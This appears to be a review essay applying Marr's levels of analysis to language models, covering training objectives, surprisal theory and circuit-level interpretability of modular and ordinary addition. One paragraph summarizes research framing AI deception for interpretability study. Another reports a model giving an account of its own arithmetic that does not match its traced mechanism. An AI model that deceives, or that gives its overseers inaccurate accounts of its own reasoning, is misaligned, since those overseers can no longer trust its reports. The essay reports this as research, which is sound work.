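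Hamrick and Mohamed themselves look beyond the training objective in another example, a tool that predicts when hospital patients will get worse. They describe its goal as improving patient outcomes, and they ask which predictions leave staff enough time to act. A network could predict deterioration very accurately and still be useless if its warnings came too late.

The user's task is also a poor description of a language model as a whole, since a person may ask the same model to translate a letter and then check a proof. The model resembles the microprocessor that ran Donkey Kong, whose transistors had no role specific to any game. But the microprocessor's adders work equally well for every program, whereas a language model's original training to predict text can affect its performance on tasks that seem unrelated.

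### Predicting mistakes from the objective

In a 2024 paper, McCoy and colleagues used the training objective to predict such effects. They reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability doesn't affect which answer is right. Decoding a simple cipher is such a task, because the coded letters determine the message, however improbable it is.

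A simplified version of their argument uses Bayes' rule:

p(answer given prompt) ∝ p(prompt given answer) × p(answer)

Suppose a model has processed a coded message imperfectly, so that the evidence favors the correct sentence over a similar wrong one by only 9 to 1. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as common in ordinary text, the odds become 9 to 20, and the correct sentence has a 31% probability. With evidence of 999 to 1, that probability would be 98%. How common each sentence is in ordinary text therefore matters little when a model decodes reliably.

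The experiments supported the prediction. *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. When counting the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

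These figures are out of date, because GPT-4 came out in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length before answering. In 2024, McCoy and several of the same colleagues tested an early model of that kind, OpenAI's o1. It did much better than its predecessors, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and it needed less intermediate reasoning in those cases. Current models can also write and run a short program to decode a message, and the program's output doesn't depend on how common the sentence is.

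This supports Marr's approach, since McCoy and colleagues predicted a surprising pattern of errors without looking inside any network. But the objective let them predict only the direction of the effect. Its size depends on how reliably a particular model decodes, which is a fact about the learned function.

Ku and colleagues also describe tests that start from the rules of a task instead of the objective. They liken this method to Marr's argument about the cash register. If A and B are any two events, then coherent judgments of probability satisfy

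P(A) + P(not A) − 1 = 0

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

The probabilities of rain and no rain should add up to 1, so someone who gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 40% chance is off by 0.1. Judgments from GPT and LLaMA models broke rules like this one systematically, in ways that resembled human judgments. When choosing between gambles, models chose almost perfectly if they wrote out their reasoning first, but erratically if they did not.

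Incoherent probabilities may not be errors by the standard of next-word prediction. The people who wrote the training text are incoherent too, so a model that predicts their text well might have to reproduce their inconsistencies. Incoherent probabilities are wrong only relative to the user's task, which is another reason not to choose a single candidate for the computational level.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

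A language model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. Researchers call this in-context learning. Unlike in ordinary training, the weights don't change. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues described it in 2021 as Bayesian inference, in which the examples are evidence about which task the prompt contains. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues described it as gradient descent, and showed that one layer of a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in its input.

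The two descriptions sound like rivals, but they can both be true. Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, then asks what goes with 3. Assume that each output is the input times an unknown number *w*, plus noise with a variance of 1, and that before seeing any examples the best guess about *w* is a bell curve around 0, also with a variance of 1. Bayes' rule then gives an average estimate of

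w = (1×2 + 2×4) / (1² + 2² + 1) = 10/6 ≈ 1.67

so the best answer for 3 is 5. It is less than 6 because of the initial expectation that *w* is near 0.

Gradient descent can reach the same answer in steps. It starts with *w* = 0 and tries to reduce the squared errors on the two examples plus a penalty for large values of *w*. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.1 × (10 − 6w):

| Steps taken | w | Answer for 3 |
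| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 4.7 |
| Many | 1.67 | 5.0 |

Here Bayes' rule specifies what to compute, and gradient descent is an algorithm for computing it. The two descriptions conflict only if the network stops early or uses a penalty that doesn't match the initial expectation. A network that always stops after two steps outputs 4.2, so it computes a different function from the one Bayes' rule specifies.

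We also have a reason to expect next-word prediction to produce something like Bayesian inference. Ku and colleagues point out that good prediction requires a summary of the earlier text that keeps everything relevant to what comes next. For some kinds of data, the updated probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the possible explanations are such a summary. In the example, anyone who has the updated curve for *w* no longer needs the individual pairs.

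The answer depends on the network's training. If every training example used a multiplier of either 0.5 or 2, a Bayesian who knew this would be almost certain that *w* is 2 and would answer 5.98. Daniel Wurgaft, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues studied this contrast in 2025 with transformers trained on artificial mixtures of tasks. They compared the networks with a memorizing strategy, which covers only the tasks in the training data, and a generalizing strategy, which covers the whole range those tasks came from. A weighted average of the two strategies predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without any information about the networks' weights.

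Wurgaft and colleagues explained the balance between generalizing and memorizing as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorizing many separate tasks is complex, so a network tends to generalize early in training and switch to memorizing later, if at all. The more tasks there are, the longer the switch takes. This explanation resembles Lieder and Griffiths' analysis of limited human minds, in which the best procedure depends on how much computation it requires. Wurgaft and colleagues' account is impressive for artificial tasks whose full range the experimenters know, but nobody has a list of the tasks in a large language model's training text.

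### Sorting research by Marr's levels

Several groups have proposed using Marr's levels to organize interpretability research, which tries to explain how networks produce their outputs. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply the levels to deception by AI systems. At the computational level, researchers would ask what counts as lying for such a system and what function deception serves in its behavior. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the system represents the truth and combines it with an intention to deceive. At the implementational level, they would look for the parts of the network responsible.

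He and colleagues find that most existing work addresses implementation, and that the computational level, "which is perhaps primary," has received comparatively little attention. They illustrate the problem with a researcher who finds units that become active whenever a model gives a false answer. The units might be involved in deception, or they might reflect uncertainty about a question the model often gets wrong. Without a definition that separates lies from mistakes, the researcher can't design an experiment to tell which.

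Davies and Khakzar focus on the algorithmic level. They distinguish semantic interpretation, the study of what properties a network represents, from algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on them. They say that without such work, one can apply Marr's algorithmic level to a trained network only trivially, by calling its lists of numbers "representations" and all of its arithmetic "the algorithm".

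Behavior can also provide evidence about the algorithm, as it did for human stereo vision. Ku and colleagues discuss models that handle both images and text and easily find an object that differs from the others in one feature, such as a red shape among green ones. The models do worse when the target is a combination of features, such as a red square among red circles and green squares, and worse still as the number of objects grows. When describing a scene with a red square and a blue circle, they may report a red circle. People make similar errors when they must take in several objects at once. Ku and colleagues infer that the models also process objects in parallel and build their descriptions from shared features, which can get mixed up.

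The proposals don't agree on where the levels begin and end:

| Proposal | Computational | Algorithmic | Implementational |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hamrick and Mohamed | Goal of training | Learning algorithm | Network design and software |
| Ku and colleagues | Training objective and ideal solutions | Representations and processes, studied through behavior | Artificial neurons and circuits |
| Davies and Khakzar | Desired mapping from inputs to outputs | Learned representations and operations, including circuits | Physical or software medium |
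| Kelly | Next-token prediction | Learned representations and procedures | Transformer design and parallel hardware |

Angelou (2025) concludes in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* that Marr's scheme is useful for language models but is a "leaky abstraction", because researchers have to argue for where they draw the lines between levels. The table supports this, since Ku and colleagues classify a circuit inside a network as implementation, while Davies and Khakzar classify it as part of the algorithm.

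Much of this disagreement is harmless, because on McClamrock's account one circuit can belong to both levels. Hamrick and Mohamed's learning algorithm and Davies and Khakzar's learned operations don't compete either, because training a network and running it are separate processes, each with its own three levels. The choice of task at the computational level matters more, because it determines what counts as an error. Repeating a common misconception may be correct if the model's task is to predict text, but an error if its task is to answer questions.

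### Word probabilities and human reading

Psychologists also use −log p, the error that training reduces in a language model, to explain human reading. They call it surprisal. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale introduced in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, a word takes more effort to read when its surprisal is higher. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1/100 has a surprisal of 4.6, so the second should take longer to read. Levy's explanation is that a less predictable word makes readers revise more of what they believed about the sentence.

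Researchers who use surprisal theory now usually take word probabilities from language models. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) treats the theory as a computational-level explanation, which doesn't specify the algorithm people use to make predictions. In 2026, several linguists and computer scientists disputed whether the models' probabilities can support such an explanation.

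*Surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model's probabilities can't serve as a theory, because researchers who use them don't know what produced them. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues examined three small models, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, using 3,085 sentences that people had completed. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia were highly correlated (0.92). But the models differed greatly when the team converted the signals at each layer into guesses about the next word. Pythia's early guesses were mostly strings of symbols, but the share of real words rose rapidly and leveled off around layer 10 of 13. RoBERTa began with words, lost them in the middle layers and recovered them at the end. GPT-2's guesses were mostly words throughout, apart from a dip just before the last layer.

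These findings don't count against a computational-level theory. Marr expected different algorithms to carry out the same computation, and a correlation of 0.92 is what one would hope for if the models estimate the same quantity. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, adds that the argument would rule out any measurement of a computational theory, since every measurement depends on some algorithm. Cotterell also complains that Buxó-Lugo and colleagues never define a black box.

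They have a stronger point about relying on statistical fit. The Natural Stories Corpus, a popular set of reading times, originally paired the times with the wrong words, off by one position. Earlier studies had reported that surprisal predicted those times well. If a theory is supposed to explain the effort of reading a particular word, its success with a neighboring word's reading time should have raised questions.

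Cotterell's own objection is that surprisal theory can fit any pattern of reading difficulty if researchers are free to choose the language model. For difficulties *d*, one can simply define the probabilities as

q(word) = e^(−d(word)) / (sum of e^(−d) over all possible words)

Imagine that only three words can follow "The dog buried the":

| Word | Difficulty | Constructed probability | Surprisal |
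| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bone | 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| ball | 2 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| theory | 3 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

Each word's difficulty equals its surprisal plus 0.59, so the theory fits perfectly. If people had found "bone" the hardest word and "theory" the easiest, we could have swapped their probabilities and got the same fit.

Cotterell thinks that, in practice, most researchers have assumed the right probabilities were those of ordinary text, which implies that better models of text should predict reading better. But Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023 that as transformers get larger, their fit to reading times improves up to a point, then gets worse. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* disputes the significance of this result because predictions from the middle layers of large models still match reading data well. Cotterell replies that this doesn't support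 the assumption about text, since these predictions aren't the model's best estimate of what comes next.

Bayesian models of perception had the same problem, since theorists could choose the prior beliefs after seeing the data, and the remedy is also the same. Cotterell wants researchers to derive the probabilities from facts about readers, such as the limits of memory, that they have established without using reading times. Michael Hahn and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2022. They worked out which words a reader with limited memory should keep in order to predict the rest of a sentence, and three experiments with complicated nested sentences confirmed their predictions. Cotterell notes that this is only a partial remedy, because Hahn's group still took the underlying probabilities from GPT-2.

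Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, see a parallel in the 1960s, when psychologists tried to predict the difficulty of a sentence from the number of grammatical transformations it involved. That theory also related a single measure of complexity to a single measure of difficulty. As psychologists found exceptions, they gave it up and turned to the steps by which people process a sentence. Nair and Phillips think something similar is happening with language models' probabilities, which mix up what is likely in context with what is merely related in meaning and don't capture the size of some difficulties with syntax. They recommend models of the algorithm, including ones in which the brain continually compares its predictions with its input. One such model predicted reading times about as well as language models of similar size.

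Surprisal theory can be a computational-level theory, because Levy's account of revising beliefs gives a reason for reading effort to depend on a word's probability. But the probabilities from a language model are only estimates of what a reader expects. If researchers choose the model because it fits the reading times, that fit can't also confirm the theory.

### Are language models models of the mind?

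Futrell and Mahowald claim that language models can serve as model systems for human language, much as biologists use mice to study disease. In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) rejects this claim at each of Marr's levels.

Resnik spends the least time on implementation, where hardly anyone claims a close match. At the algorithmic level, he disputes the argument that systems solving the same hard problem will converge on similar mechanisms. Sharks and dolphins both hunt fish, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Biologists use ferrets to study influenza because they already know that ferrets' lungs work like ours, not because of how sick ferrets get. Resnik also imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become brilliant conversationalists, and he sees no reason to expect their brains to work like human brains.

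At the computational level, Resnik objects that even with a good match, researchers would still have to connect it to a biologically plausible algorithm that runs in real time. This is the weakest part of his case. The demand is fair for a complete explanation, but Marr's scheme allows a computational theory to be correct before anyone has found the algorithm. A better objection at this level would be that people don't use language to predict the next word, so a language model's training objective can't explain why human language is the way it is.

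Futrell and Mahowald reply that scientists would learn a great deal from the aliens, and that dolphin scientists who acquired some sharks would have to reconsider what catching fish requires. They also think language is a more unified problem than Resnik allows, which makes convergence more likely. They cite evidence that language models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences, but accept that researchers have to demonstrate convergence in each case.

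Resnik is right that fluent output is poor evidence for a shared algorithm. Running time is better evidence, as his own example from computing shows. A program can compute the Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it, by working forward through the list or by repeatedly breaking each number down into the two before it. Both methods give the same output, but the 30th number takes fewer than 30 additions the first way and more than 800,000 the second, so we can tell the programs apart by timing them. Psychologists measure reading times for much the same reason. A dolphin scientist who studied sharks would learn that catching fish doesn't require echoes, but would still have to study dolphins to find out how they catch fish.

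## How a trained network computes it

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can inspect all its weights, calculate the activity of every unit exactly, and change either. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that we know essentially everything about such a network at Marr's implementational level and still don't understand it. Jonas and Kording were in a similar position with their microprocessor, since they could follow every transistor.

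Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm a trained network uses from its weights and activity. They look for circuits, which are groups of the network's parts that together perform a recognizable part of the computation. Modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, has become their standard test case because it is simple and mathematicians understand it completely.

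### Adding on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock are added this way with a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. If the modulus is 7, then 5 + 4 gives 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They showed it 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got the training pairs right but kept failing on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

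The trained network turns each number into an angle, which it represents by a cosine and a sine. For a modulus P, the number *a* gets the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2πk/P and the frequency *k* is a whole number. The network then adds the angles using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network scores each possible answer *c* by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. It doesn't have to calculate the remainder, because a full turn around the circle leads back to the starting point.

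For 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7 and a frequency of 1, each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97. The number 4 is at 205.7 degrees, with a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43. The identities give

cos = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The scores confirm it:

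| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding a second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because the two frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. This matters more with a modulus of 113, where a single frequency would give some wrong answers a score of 0.998. The network used five frequencies.

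Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. When they replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units in its main processing layer with simple wave formulas, its accuracy stayed the same. The network got clearly worse when they removed any of the five frequencies from its output, and better when they removed everything else. The account also explained the delay. The circle algorithm developed gradually while the network was still failing on unseen pairs, and its accuracy on them jumped only after the training procedure, which penalized large weights, had removed the memorized answers.

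The mathematics of modular addition helped Nanda and colleagues work out the network's algorithm, but they had not predicted the algorithm from it. Tom Lieberum, one of the team, first noticed surprising periodic patterns inside an early network. Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights using Fourier transforms, which suit this task because their waves can repeat every 113 numbers, as the sums do. Marr had bet that nobody could ever understand the fast Fourier transform from a computer's transistors. Nanda recovered a procedure built on Fourier transforms from individual weights, although his network performed only one task, unlike an IBM 370.

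### Clocks and pizzas

In a transformer, a mechanism called attention controls how much each part of the input contributes at a given point. It can also multiply signals together, which the trigonometric identities require. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with a modulus of 59, some with normal attention and some with attention fixed so that it could only add the inputs in constant proportions. Both kinds learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but the networks with fixed attention used a different algorithm.

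These networks take the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. In the example with a modulus of 7, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies in the direction of 231.4 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 degrees after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. The numbers 1 and 1 also add up to 2, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 51.4 degrees. Doubling that angle also gives 102.9 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network has to find the right line, or the right pair of opposite pizza slices. Zhong and colleagues named this the Pizza algorithm and called the earlier one the Clock. The Pizza algorithm can double an angle without multiplying signals, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ordinary units can easily compute absolute values.

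The drawback is that some midpoints lie close to the center, where the lines are hard to tell apart. The score for an answer *c* is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The correct answer scores 0.90 for 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for 3 and 6, which also add up to 2. The Clock algorithm gives 1 in both cases. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. When they isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%.

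Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the Clock algorithm and those with weak attention the Pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed stronger attention before the Clock became the more common result. If we count a network's design as its hardware, this fits Marr's view that the choice of algorithm usually depends on the hardware. A theory of modular addition would not have revealed the Pizza algorithm, because both algorithms perform the same task. The researchers found it because they knew that the Clock needs multiplication and had built networks that lacked the usual means of multiplying.

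The two algorithms don't account for every trained network. Only about a third of the paper's one-layer transformers met its standard for circular representations, as did about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the paper left for later study.

### One scheme for both algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one scheme. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which concerns recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only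 10 is on both lists. One can therefore add with a modulus of 91 by adding separately with moduli of 7 and 13, then finding the number that fits both results.

McCracken and colleagues expected networks to do this whenever the modulus had suitable factors. Their early networks tended to learn frequencies that divide the modulus, but they also learned others, and the units for those looked the same. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats exactly every six numbers, so a unit that follows it responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, the same wave repeats about every 6.09 numbers, so the unit still picks out a group of numbers, but only approximately. McCracken and colleagues concluded that the networks use an approximate form of the theorem, in which each frequency narrows down the answer and the output layer finds the number that fits all of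 them.

Unlike either earlier account, the scheme predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain networks without attention. Of the three discoveries, this one drew most on the mathematics of the task, since the researchers had a theorem in mind before they looked. But the exact theorem was the wrong theory, and they corrected it by examining the units.

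They compare the scheme to a general method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different kinds of list. The comparison is fair and fits McClamrock's view that one system can have algorithms at several levels of detail. Because the scheme is general, it gives less information about any particular network. It does not predict, for example, that a Pizza network will have lower confidence in its answer to 3 + 6 than to 5 + 4.

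Later work supports the general account. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) derives the Pizza algorithm's disk as a flattened projection of a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, and argues that networks tend to arrive at a common arrangement of outputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds waves and trigonometric identities in an image-generation network that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that a general theory of how classifiers organize their categories would have predicted 58 dimensions for a modulus of 59, while circles need only two.

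Knowing the mathematics can also suggest the wrong explanation. Shuffles of a deck form a group, as numbers with a modulus do, because one shuffle followed by another is again a shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai and colleagues extended the circle account to such groups using representation theory, in which matrices play the role of rotations. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then analyzed networks trained in the same way on shuffles, and reported in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the networks work with sets of related shuffles, such as all those that put the first card third. Both accounts use standard mathematics of the task, so the mathematics could not settle which one described the networks.

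### How 36 + 59 becomes 95

Language models add ordinary numbers, without a modulus, among many other tasks. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues searched several models for the parts that matter for arithmetic and found a small set of units that each follow a simple rule. One unit might respond when a number falls within a certain range, another when the result fits some numerical pattern, and each makes the answers that fit its rule more likely. No single rule is enough, but together they usually produce the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models rely on a bag of heuristics rather than a general algorithm or memorized sums.

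In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied some of the same models and described them very differently. They reported that the models represent a number as a point on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They proposed that the models add using a version of the Clock algorithm.

On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, each step is 36 degrees. The number 36 is in the same place as 6, at 216 degrees, and 59 is in the same place as 9, at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn. That is the position of 5, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. But 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees away, so this circle is better for estimating a sum than for determining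 its last digit.

Also in 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at roughly 92, and another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit is 5. Combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. The traced paths contained no such procedure. A model can learn to explain addition from written explanations and learn to add from the sums themselves, so its explanation need not match its method.

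These three findings conflict less than their summaries suggest. Suppose a unit follows a wave that repeats every 10 numbers and is inactive whenever the wave is below some threshold. Someone who examined that unit alone would see a rule about last digits. A unit that follows a wave with a period of 100 would seem to have a rule about a range of numbers. Anthropic's two paths likewise handle the last digit and the range. The helix may therefore describe a population of units that each look like a heuristic.

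Researchers still disagree about whether the models have a general algorithm. If one formula underlies the rules, researchers who fit it to some of the units and sums should be able to predict the rest. If the rules are unrelated, each one needs its own description, and a theory of addition in these models would be a small example of what Marr called a Type 2 theory. In either case, an investigator who began with the school algorithm would have searched for a carry that the Anthropic researchers did not find.

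### Swapping values inside a network

Matching outputs can't show which algorithm a network uses, since the Clock and Pizza algorithms both give correct sums. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioral faithfulness, where an explanation's outputs match the model's, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match too. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction, a method for testing whether the steps match.

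Suppose a researcher proposes that a network adds three numbers by first adding the first two, and that certain units hold the subtotal. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, then on 4, 5 and 7, where the subtotal should be 9. The researcher then repeats the first run but replaces the activity of those units with their activity from the second. If the proposal is right, the output changes from 6 to 9 + 3, or 12. If the units instead held the sum of the last two numbers, the output would be 1 + 12, or 13. The researcher makes many such swaps and counts how often the network's output matches the prediction.

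This is a much stronger test than comparing outputs, and experimenters can rarely do anything as precise in a brain. But it requires a proposed algorithm and a mapping from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, write that proposing candidate algorithms is largely guesswork, and that it is often unclear how to begin for complex tasks. They also warn that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to show that the network uses the proposed algorithm. Stander and colleagues tested their account of shuffles with causal experiments of this kind, and still wrote that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about such conclusions.

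### Too many explanations

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues examined networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as "exactly one of the two inputs is on". Several circuits within one network reproduced its behavior, and a single circuit had several interpretations. When the researchers started from algorithms instead, more than one algorithm passed the causal test, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network. Sun and Toneva summarize the result as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits.

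Part of this ambiguity is familiar from Shagrir's gate, which computes OR or AND depending on which voltage stands for "true". If we relabel a unit inside a network in this way, the rest of the explanation changes to match, and every swap has the expected result under both readings, so the difference does little harm. Ambiguity matters more when the explanations locate the computation in different parts of the network or divide it into different steps, because they then predict different results from altering those parts.

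Denis Sutter and colleagues found a more basic problem the same year. Most researchers look for variables with a linear mapping, which can only add up weighted activities, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted mappings can match any network to any algorithm. A powerful enough mapping can perform the computation itself. For instance, if a network merely keeps its three inputs separate, the mapping can read off the first two and add them, and the researcher will then seem to find a subtotal that the network never computed.

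They demonstrated this with a popular test in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" (the right answer is "Mary"). Language models with random weights can't do this, yet with unrestricted mappings they matched the proposed algorithm perfectly. Hilary Putnam had argued in the 1980s that, under a suitable mapping, any ordinary physical object implements any simple automaton. The usual reply from philosophers, that the mapping must also hold for what the object would do in other circumstances, is not enough here because the language models' mappings passed tests of that sort.

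Allowing only linear mappings avoids the trivial result, but it is an assumption about how networks represent things. Davies and Khakzar describe the same dispute over probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to detect a property in a network's activity. One argument for linear probes is that a classifier's last layer has to make its categories linearly separable, and a more powerful probe may learn the task itself. As an extreme example, if researchers attached a language model to an image network and trained it to write captions, nobody would credit the image network with the prose. The argument for nonlinear probes is that networks are highly nonlinear, so they may encode some properties in ways that a linear probe misses, especially in earlier layers.

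Modular addition illustrates the difficulty. The cosine and sine of a number's angle are linear in the network's activity, but the number itself is not. A researcher who looked only for a single direction along which activity grows with the number would have missed the Clock algorithm.

### Replies to the ambiguity

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not always need a unique explanation. Someone who wants to correct a model's errors may be satisfied with any explanation that predicts what the model will do and what will happen when they alter it. This standard is sensible for engineering, but when two explanations predict equally well, it leaves open what the parts are for, which matters for Marr's purposes.

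Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard. They hold that a network's internal structure contains an explanation of its behavior, and that a good account should match the network's activity layer by layer. This rules out circuits that only give the right outputs. But judging how well a step in an explanation matches a layer's activity again requires a mapping between them, so Sutter's problem still applies unless the standard also limits which mappings are allowed.

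Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behavior in question. If the two networks use the same algorithm, a variant of the first should be no closer to the first than to the second. They measure closeness by how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activity into the other's.

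Sun and Toneva first tried this method on networks whose algorithms they knew because they had written them. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its members. A score close to 1 means that the method can't distinguish two networks. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms. Earlier researchers had found that two families of language model, GPT-2 and Pythia, use different circuits for the task with John and Mary. Sun and Toneva's scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

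If this method works more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a large one. But it still requires assumptions. It depends on linear transformations, and researchers must first identify which parts they can safely alter to make the variants. It can also show that two networks share an algorithm, but not what the algorithm is or why it suits the task.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to have the same circuit. The circuits might perform the same function, appear at the same stage of training, occupy similar positions, connect to other parts in the same way, or have similar arrangements of weights. Trott examined attention heads (the separate units of attention in a transformer) that attend to the preceding token. In four sizes of Pythia, with nine training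 runs of each, these heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied considerably more than their timing. Two models may therefore share a circuit in one sense and not in another, so anyone who claims that circuits are universal has to specify which sense they mean.

### What researchers have to assume

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the field and propose a common framework for evaluating its claims. They report growing calls for falsifiable and reproducible explanations, and list false confidence from partial or incorrect explanations as one risk of relying on this research for safety. Many recent studies begin with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features. The survey lists their failures, including duplicated features and features that change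 when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different starting point.

Individual features can still pass demanding tests. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and responds most strongly only to that bridge. When Anthropic's researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge even when asked about food at McDonald's. The test for such a feature is fairly clear because people can recognize its subject in the input. They cannot recognize an intermediate step in a calculation this way, so researchers depend more on a proposed algorithm.

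Every search for a circuit also begins with a choice of behavior. The researcher selects inputs, decides what counts as a correct output, and looks for the parts of the network that matter for that behavior. This requires only a rough idea of the task, such as knowing that the sentence about John should end with "Mary". Without that, the search may not narrow anything down. Sun and Toneva point out that the parts of a language model that matter for predicting text in general may be the entire model.

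A theory of what a network is rewarded for in training can help researchers choose which of its parts to study. Trott suggests looking for parts whose work is closely tied to predicting the next word, and attention heads that track the preceding word are a good example. This is a modest use of the theory, since it helps researchers decide where to look but doesn't give them the algorithm.

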